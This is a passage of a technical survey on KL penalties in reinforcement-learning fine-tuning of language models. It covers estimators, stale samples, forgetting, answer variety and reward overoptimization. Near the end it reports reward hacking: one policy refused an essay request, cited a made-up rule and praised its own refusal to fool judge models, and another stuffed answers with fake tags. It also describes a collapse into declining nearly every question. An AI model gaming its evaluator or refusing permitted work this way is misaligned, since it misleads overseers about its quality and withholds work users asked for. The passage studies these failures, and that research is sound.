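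The very large multipliers occur on tokens that have become very unlikely under the policy, so fresh samples rarely contain them. In the earlier case, the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gives it 0.1. The multiplier is −999, but the token appears about once in 10,000 draws, so its average contribution is only about −0.1. These rare, large values make the gradient noisy, as they did the estimate itself. k3 in the reward has no comparable safeguard, because even its average gradient can point away from the reference model.

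Stale samples weaken this protection. If the sampling policy still gives the token a probability of 0.01, the token appears 100 times as often, and its average contribution rises to about −10. DeepSeek describes this failure in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2. When the policy's probability for a sampled token is far below the reference model's, k3 in the loss gives the token disproportionate weight. The resulting updates are noisy, and as they accumulate, the quality of later samples falls and training becomes unstable.

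Stale samples also make k1 in the loss worse, because its average gradient is zero only for samples from the current policy. With the policy at (0.9, 0.1) and a sampling policy at (0.8, 0.2), the average is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. Training then raises z and moves the policy further from both the sampling policy and the reference model. More generally, k1 in the loss pushes the policy away from whatever distribution produced the data. Shah and colleagues found results consistent with this when they split each batch of 1,024 into smaller batches for several updates. k1 in the reward remained stable, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became more unstable than with fresh samples.

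### The missing importance weight

To correct a KL estimate for stale samples, each token's term is weighted by w = π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the sampling policy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GRPO applies this weight to the advantage but not to the KL term. Starting from the penalized objective, they derive the weight each form of the KL needs, and for GRPO they replace k3 with w · k3.

This change does more than correct for stale data. The weight contains π_θ, so the code differentiates it along with k3:

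∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · ∇log π_θ + w · (1 − r) · ∇log π_θ = −w · log r · ∇log π_θ

Putting the penalty in the loss normally drops the first part. When that part is included, the ratio r cancels, which leaves the same multiplier as k1 in the reward, times the weight w that corrects for the age of the data. Even with fresh samples, where w equals 1, including the first part changes the gradient from that of the forward KL to that of the reverse KL.

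For the policy (0.9, 0.1), the reference (0.5, 0.5) and samples from (0.8, 0.2), plain k3 in the loss gives an average gradient of 0.756. Multiplying k3 by the importance weight w gives 0.198, the correct value. If the code treats w as a constant, the result is 0.4, because w then corrects for the sampling distribution but the term from differentiating w is still missing.

DeepSeek-V3.2 uses w · k3 in its loss. For the nearly abandoned token, this changes the multiplier from −999 to −6.9w, and w is small for a token whose probability has fallen since sampling. DeepSeek says the correction removes systematic error and helps training converge stably. Its report also describes adjusting the penalty's strength by domain.

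The correction is exact for the KL at one position, given the text before it. But the earlier tokens also came from the older policy, and correcting for the whole response would mean multiplying the weights of all its tokens. Shah and colleagues note that this product varies too much to be practical for long responses. So none of their configurations has an exact gradient for the whole response in the asynchronous runs.

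Zhang and colleagues tested their method, regularized policy gradient (RPG), on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant, using a 4-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 8,000 tokens. At the final step, one RPG version with the reverse KL scored 50.7% on the 2025 problems, against 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. Another reverse-KL version scored 45.4% on the 2024 problems, below DAPO's 54.4%, while the forward-KL version of the same loss reached 59.4%. The gains over GRPO can't be credited to restoring the missing weight alone, since RPG also updated the reference model during training and used DAPO's data filtering and wider clipping range. The forward KL's good results suggest it is a workable penalty when its gradient is correct.

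### What happens to the penalty on the way to the gradient

Putting the penalty in the reward makes it part of the advantage, so anything the training code does to advantages also affects the penalty. In PPO-based RLHF, each token receives −β · k1 as a reward, and the last token also receives the score for the whole response. *From Estimation to Optimization*, a summary of the work by Liu and colleagues, explains that the code calculates k1 from the sampling policy's probabilities and then holds it fixed. The critic's predictions include future penalties, so an early token's advantage reflects the KL at later positions, which per-token losses ignore.

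A penalty in the reward becomes part of the advantage, which PPO multiplies by the probability ratio, with clipping. As Liu and colleagues point out, this gives the penalty its importance weight without a separate correction. Clipping can also remove the penalty's effect. Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.3, above a limit of 1.2, and its advantage is still positive after the penalty. The token's gradient is then zero, so the penalty no longer moves the policy back toward the reference model. If the penalty is large enough to make the advantage negative, the gradient is nonzero and lowers the token's probability.

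Normalization can change the penalty's strength much more. Suppose four responses to a question have estimated KLs of 5, 6, 7 and 8 nats, and GRPO code subtracts β times these from the rewards, with β = 0.04. If the first two responses are correct (reward 1) and the others are wrong (reward 0), the penalized rewards are 0.80, 0.76, −0.28 and −0.32. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.04, 0.96, −0.96 and −1.04, which depend mostly on correctness. If all four are correct, the penalized rewards are 0.80, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.68, and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Only the KL now separates the responses, and dividing by the much smaller standard deviation makes the advantages about as large as when correctness varied. Any positive β would give the same four advantages.

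When the penalty is in the loss, β stays the same however much the rewards vary. If all four responses are correct, the penalty still applies at its usual strength. It also applies to tokens whose probability ratios are outside the clipping range. The drawback is that the penalty lacks the importance weight unless the developers add it.

Shah and colleagues avoided the normalization problem because their baselines subtract an average without dividing by the standard deviation. Their results for k1 in the reward therefore may not carry over to GRPO in its original form. An alternative that leaves normalization unchanged is k2 in the loss, with an importance weight for stale data. Liu and colleagues recommend it alongside k1 in the reward. They also mention bounded penalties, such as one from MiniMax-01 whose multiplier stays between −1 and 1.

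### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a harder test of k3. They start with a masked response and fill in tokens over several steps, in no fixed order, so they don't have the usual next-token probabilities. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole response as one action. They use a lower bound on its log-probability instead of the log-probability itself, and estimate the bound by masking random parts of the response and measuring how well the model restores them.

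The KL estimate then depends on the difference between two whole-response values, and k3 contains the exponential of that difference. If the reference model's value is 5 nats higher than the policy's, then with the penalty in the loss, the multiplier is −5 for k2 and −147 for k3. At 10 nats, the multipliers are −10 and −22,025. k3 also exponentiates errors in the lower bound, whereas k2 only squares the difference.

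Ou and colleagues compared the three formulas while training on Sudoku puzzles, with the KL estimate in the loss. With k2, the reward rose steadily and reached the highest level. With k3, it stayed low throughout. With k1, it rose at first, then fluctuated violently and fell to zero partway through the run.

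## What the penalty preserves: fluent text, earlier skills and variety

A reward measures only part of what makes a response good, so developers rely on the KL penalty to preserve readable language, skills from earlier training and variety in the model's answers. How much the penalty helps depends on how far training would move the model without it.

### Fluent text

The penalty began as a way to keep generated sequences natural. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of real melodies, then fine-tuned it with rewards based on rules of music theory. A dull tune can satisfy such rules because they cover only some features of a good melody. The method therefore penalized the KL divergence from the original network, which kept the new melodies close to real ones in features the rules didn't cover.

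*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied the penalty when training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on rewards learned from human comparisons. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters chose the continuation with the most positive sentiment. The raters judged style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to score very low. The penalty still kept the model close to the original, so the text remained natural English even though the reward was wrong.

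Under the tilted distribution, this protection fails when β is too small relative to the difference in reward. Suppose a garbled continuation earns 0.5 more reward than a fluent one, but its log-probability under the reference model is 20 nats lower. The extra reward offsets 0.5/β nats. At β = 0.1 that is 5 nats, so the fluent version is still about 3 million times as likely under the optimal policy. At β = 0.02 it is 25 nats, and the garbled version is about 150 times as likely as the fluent one.

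Nobody knows such gaps in advance. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for the KL and used the controller described earlier to adjust β after every batch:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_next = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Because β can change by at most 2% per batch, doubling it takes at least about 35 batches. Unlike a fixed β, a KL target doesn't depend on the units of the reward. In the three-response example, a target of 0.25 nats gives β = 1, and a target of 2.5 nats gives β = 0.25.

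These systems are now mainly of historical interest. A current chat model learns to write fluent answers during supervised fine-tuning, and its reward model usually compares whole responses, so garbled text tends to earn less reward too. Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty, according to Lambert, but many recent experiments fix β before training instead of adjusting it to reach a target KL divergence.

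Training without a KL penalty can still destabilize a modern model. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO on dialogue, scored by a learned reward model, and on programming problems, scored by compiling and testing the code. Without a KL penalty, the reward rose, then dropped suddenly while the KL spiked. With a fixed penalty, training was stable, but the KL and the reward both leveled off. Ma and colleagues interpret the failure as a collapse into incoherent text. Other kinds of instability could produce the same reward and KL curves, so this is weaker evidence about fluency than a direct rating of the text would be.

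The same experiments included an alternative to the penalty, in which the reference model made the smallest corrections it could to each of the policy's responses and repeated good ones word for word. The policy then trained on the corrected version if it earned a higher reward than the original. The KL to the reference model kept rising, but training stayed stable and the reward went higher than with the fixed penalty. A policy can therefore move far from its reference model without training becoming unstable, as long as something other than the penalty corrects bad text.

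### Earlier skills

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised fine-tuning, even with no penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs, all at β = 0, improved on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only with a loss of earlier skills, which was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

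Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), measured on prompts from the new task. This is convenient because it doesn't require testing the model's earlier skills, which nobody can list in full. The KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on a toy problem (the often-quoted R² = 0.96) and 71% for the language models (R² = 0.71).

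The toy problem used a small network that first learned to classify pictures of digits and of clothing. Further training covered only digits and accepted any digit of the right parity, so for an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Forgetting was the drop in accuracy on clothing. The reverse KL, which the usual penalty limits, predicted forgetting almost as well as the forward KL did, with an R² of 0.93. Changes in the weights or internal activations predicted it less well, with an R² of at most 0.58.

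Shenfeld and colleagues also used this setup to test directly whether closeness to the original network matters more than the algorithm. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on labels drawn from that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to preserve old skills because the network it produces stays close to the original.

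Reinforcement learning ends up close to the starting model because it trains on the policy's own responses. An update can only reinforce answers that the current policy already gives fairly often, whereas a supervised dataset may contain text that the model would almost never write. On the chemistry questions, an algorithm that reinforced the policy's own correct answers and ignored its wrong ones behaved much like GRPO. An offline method that also learned from wrong answers, but took them from another model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

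A second group, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), found the same gap between the methods but a weaker link to the KL. In *Retaining by Doing*, they trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO with β = 0.05.

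Across all the models, tasks and methods tested, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show why the correlation wasn't higher. The drop is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Training method | KL, general knowledge | Drop | KL, Countdown | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
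| Supervised, on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO has by far the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But KL values are hard to compare across tasks. A KL of 34.9 came with almost no forgetting on Countdown, and a KL of 3.0 with a 14-point drop on general knowledge. The relationship also reverses for the two supervised methods on general knowledge, where the one with the higher KL forgot less. A KL limit that protects earlier skills on one task may therefore be far too loose or too strict on another.

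*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), a study of distillation, disputes that on-policy data plays any role in limiting forgetting. The study trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, using responses written by either the student or the teacher and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the responses. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, the teacher's responses caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every comparison. Students trained with the forward KL to the teacher reached 71% to 73% accuracy at both 0.00001 and 0.00005, so the lower rate did not have to reduce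 task performance.

These results don't overturn the earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate, over a similar range, and still found a gap between the best supervised and reinforcement learning runs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the models forgot less but scored lower on the new task, even with more passes over the data. The kind of supervision may account for the difference. The supervised data in *RL's Razor* included single responses written by much stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1. In the distillation experiments, the teacher came from the student's own family and supplied its full next-token probabilities, which probably required a smaller change in the student. All of the findings fit the view that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, and that a low learning rate, a similar teacher and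 on-policy data each limit that movement. However, Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting in distillation, not reinforcement learning, and their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

An explicit penalty limits the same movement, so it adds little when training already keeps the model close to the reference. Chen and colleagues tested this by running GRPO at β = 0.05 and at β = 0 on three tasks and two model families. The trade-off between gains on the target task and losses elsewhere was about the same with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

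The test covered two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, with verifiable rewards and an update after every round of sampling. Each of these conditions helps keep the model close to its starting policy. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to forget once the new behavior was far enough from anything the starting policy did. A long run or a flawed reward model could move a language model that far, and training on stale samples weakens the tendency to stay close. A penalty has more forgetting to prevent in those cases, but it would also make a distant behavior harder to learn.

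### Variety

Staying close to the starting model on average doesn't guarantee that rare answers survive. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, policy gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL to the starting model. If the policy can represent any distribution, the result is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions. The proof assumes that in each round the policy fits the reweighted answers almost exactly. A real update takes a single small gradient step, which favors answers that are already common.

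In the earlier example, let A be wrong and B and C correct, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If each answer has its own logit, the policy gradient is 0.175 for B's logit and 0.035 for C's. B's logit therefore rises five times as fast, and B becomes more likely relative to C. A policy that ends up always giving B has a reverse KL from the reference model of 1.39 nats, compared with 1.20 for the filtered model, so losing C entirely adds only 0.18 nats.

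*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* measured this kind of loss on five tasks where a program can tell different correct solutions apart. It defines variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same question are different solutions. The filtered model in the example scores 0.28, and the policy that always gives B scores zero. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning reduced variety in 14 of 15 combinations of task and algorithm. In the worst case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128.

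The same experiments tested a KL penalty toward the initial policy on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The table shows results for the strongest penalty on two tasks. In PantryPlan, the model selects ingredients that meet nutritional limits. In MathIR, it selects a sequence of algebraic operations that solves an equation, and different sequences count as different answers. Replay, the paper's remedy, stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training the model on all of them equally.

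| Task | Training | At least one of eight answers correct | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| PantryPlan | β = 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| MathIR | β = 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The success rates without a penalty are rough because they come from a separate comparison with only two runs per task. On PantryPlan, the penalty preserved nearly all of the variety and improved the success rate. On MathIR, it increased variety slightly but cut the success rate by about half compared with no penalty and by three quarters compared with replay. The penalty also compared well with replay on Python, but on a graph-coloring task, replay balanced success and variety better than any β tested.

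The choice of success measure explains part of the gain on PantryPlan. If a policy gives the same answer every time it sees a question and is right on 30% of the questions, its success rate with eight attempts is still 30%. If its attempts are instead independent and each has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of the eight is right 94% of the time. Preserving variety can therefore raise this score even if individual answers are no more accurate.

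The initial policy accounts for much of the rest. It already had a variety score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so the penalty had a lot of variety to preserve. What a penalized policy can achieve also depends on the reference model's skill. At β = 0.3, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or 28. A reference model that is right 30% of the time could reach 92%, but one that is right 1% of the time could reach only 22%. A strong penalty is therefore a poor way to preserve variety on a task the model hasn't yet learned. Replay, by contrast, can preserve only the solutions found during training.

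### When the policy stops answering

A penalty toward the reference model can also become ineffective when a policy has almost stopped doing something. One proposal for reducing made-up answers gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.82 for λ = 4.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with this reward and a KL penalty can instead produce a model that declines to answer almost every question.

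Let p = σ(v) be the probability that the policy answers, where v is a logit, and let m be the average reward for answering. The reference model's logit is v₀. The gradients with respect to v are

reward: p(1 − p) · m

penalty: β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀)

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy stops answering. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the gradients of the two KL directions are:

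| Probability of answering | Gradient of reverse KL | Gradient of forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| 0.01 | −0.065 | −0.87 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0011 | −0.88 |

A negative gradient means the penalty pushes the policy to answer more often. With the reverse KL, that push nearly disappears when the policy has almost stopped answering. The total penalty for declining everything is also small, because the KL divergence is then only log(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.02 at β = 0.01.

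This would do little harm if every question had its own logit. The reward would raise v for easy questions and lower it for hard ones, and each logit would settle at v₀ + m/β. In a neural network, however, all questions share parameters. If answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. Once the model rarely answers, its correct answers are too rare to reverse the change. The failure can be hard to see in the training curve, because the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero as the model stops answering.

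Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions from a group that the model normally answered well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002, the measured gradient of the reward was zero, and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10^−10. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

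When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty, the median for the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which identified the reward signal as the cause of the collapse. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse was temporary. The model declined almost everything for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again. Its median returned to 1.0, but its average probability of answering recovered only to 0.65, so it still declined many questions that it could answer.

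Unlike the reverse KL, the forward KL grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. With a single shared logit, an average loss of 0.5 points per answer and β = 0.01, the policy would settle at answering 1.8% of questions under the forward KL, and a fraction of about 10^−21 under the reverse KL. The gradient of GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss, matches that of the forward KL only on average. Nearly all of it here would come from the rare samples in which the policy does answer, so training could go a long time with no correction and then receive a very large one.

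Che and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence estimate. The reward combines correctness with a score for how well the estimate matches the outcome. After training, developers choose the confidence threshold for answering. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

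## Does the penalty limit reward overoptimization? The measurements

A policy can stay fluent, keep its earlier skills and still learn to exploit errors in its reward. Its proxy reward then keeps rising while its true quality levels off or falls, which is called reward overoptimization. Measuring this takes a second, more trustworthy score that is not used in training, called the gold reward. Experiments disagree about whether a KL penalty keeps a run from ending with a low gold reward, which early stopping also does, and about whether it raises the best gold reward the run reaches at any point.

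### A reward model in place of human raters

Human ratings cost too much to track a policy's quality throughout many training runs, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized policies against the proxies. Most policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned with supervised learning to follow instructions. The researchers set the initial policy's average score to zero and the gold reward's variance to one.

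The study used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. PPO had no KL penalty except in one experiment. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n changes no weights, but the responses it selects follow a different distribution from the model's. The KL from that distribution to the model's has a simple formula:

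KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. Selection makes that response n · u^(n−1) times as likely. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u], which equals log n − (n − 1)/n because E[log u] is −1/n.

For n = 4, the KL is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only 10.0 for n = 60,000.

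The formula measures how strongly selection favors some whole responses over others. It doesn't depend on quality, so picking the last of four responses in alphabetical order gives the same 0.64 nats as picking the best one. It also assumes that no two responses tie. In the earlier three-response example, where the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, best-of-4 often draws the same response more than once, so its true KL is 0.46 nats.

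### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows simple curves in d, the square root of the KL from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger a makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it decline earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, where the gold reward is 1.25, and the reward falls back to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, where the gold reward is about 1.8, and the reward falls back to zero at about 148 nats.

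Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small KLs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve. The rise and fall are therefore better established than the exact formula.

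Larger proxy models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while the coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the invented example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.35 would raise the KL at the peak from 20 to 41 nats. More comparison data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

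Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, selecting for a proxy reward 2 points higher raises the gold reward by 1 point on average. Half the apparent gain is false, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better from data in which none were too long. A penalty on distance from the initial policy should prevent this kind of failure.

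### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested that idea by adding a KL penalty of varying strength to the reward, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, runs with a penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without one, but not measurably more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

With a penalty, the gold reward leveled off sooner, at a value that the run without a penalty also reached on its way to a higher KL. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping. The penalty could still help developers avoid the decline in gold reward, but so could saving an earlier checkpoint. Either way, they need some measure of true quality to choose β or the stopping point.

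Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves from the latest policy, and they observed that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

The same experiments show why KL is a poor measure of optimization across methods. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also overoptimized at a much higher KL. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the initial policy, while PPO builds each step on the last and can change the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of the KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold reward peaked higher. A safe KL for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to a safe KL for a trained policy.

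### How much KL the comparison data can support

The right amount of KL also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL of at most K nats:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt.

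The limit from K holds because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), so 2 nats allow a gain of at most two standard deviations of gold reward, and 8 nats at most four. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of the relevant ones.

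KL beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore brings no further gain. With p = 0.01, this threshold is 3.0 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. A thousand times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 80%. In this theory, the ideal proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and optimizing it further never lowers the expected gold reward. Real proxies make worse errors, which is why the measured gold reward eventually falls.

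To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to tell the two apart. With the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage.

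Aouad and colleagues found similar results when they approximated the tilted distribution by reweighting the 8,192 responses. None of these experiments involved training a policy with reinforcement learning, so they show what an exact optimizer of the penalized objective would achieve, not what PPO or GRPO does.

### A sweep of β with language-model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-reward design with current models. The gold judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used the small judges' scores as the reward for GRPO. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

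Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking, earning close to the maximum reward from its own judge while its gold score fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its fall, but did not prevent the reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters, and compared KL penalties of β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every value, which Liu and colleagues describe as consistent with the 2022 finding.

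In runs without a penalty, policies trained with reasoning judges also earned high scores from the gold judge, but not by writing better answers. Asked for an essay on good habits, one policy refused, cited a made-up rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge scored such responses highly even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target this tactic. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3.

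A small gap between proxy and gold rewards therefore does not prove good behavior when both come from language models, because one trick can fool both. Agreement between the judges on a fixed test set does not guarantee good behavior either. A 14-billion-parameter judge using scoring criteria written by the gold judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3 on a standard scale), yet the policies trained with the larger judge still lost gold reward.

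### A judge that sees the correct answer

Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit from the penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. The reward combined this score with points for the right format. The gold measure was true accuracy, which a program computed by checking the final answers, so persuasive text couldn't affect it.

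The table shows accuracy on test problems. The last column shows the same training with a program in place of the judge.

| Policy | Regularization | Trained with the judge | Trained with exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 20.7% | 52.1% |
| | KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| | Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| | KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
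| | Gradient regularization | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems, so reinforcement learning without regularization eliminated nearly all of its measured ability. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies filled their responses with extra brackets and made-up tags that interfered with the judge's grading. The penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing.

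The evidence for the smaller model is weaker because the penalty's 3.5-point advantage is about as large as the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.8 points without regularization. The figures for the larger model include no repeated runs. With exact checks, the penalty gave no benefit, and the smaller model scored 8 points lower with it. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 throughout without tuning it, so another value might have done better in either setting.

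### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization, the method that did best in these tests, has no reference model. It subtracts a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient:

maximize J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. Suppose two peaks are equally high, but one is 100 times as sharply curved. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the gradient might be 0.1 on the gentle peak and 10 on the sharp one, so the penalties are 0.01γ and 100γ. Because training is noisy and never stays exactly at the top, the penalty strongly favors the gentle peak.

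Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors. True quality should change little between two responses with nearly the same meaning, so a large jump in proxy reward between them suggests a mistake. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and language models have neither. They also note that the method could favor a mistake that forms a broad, flat peak. But in the experiments, the gradient grew when reward hacking began.

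Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights a very small distance along that gradient and compute it again on the same responses.
3. Divide the difference between the two gradients by the size of the move. This estimates how the length of the gradient changes with the weights.
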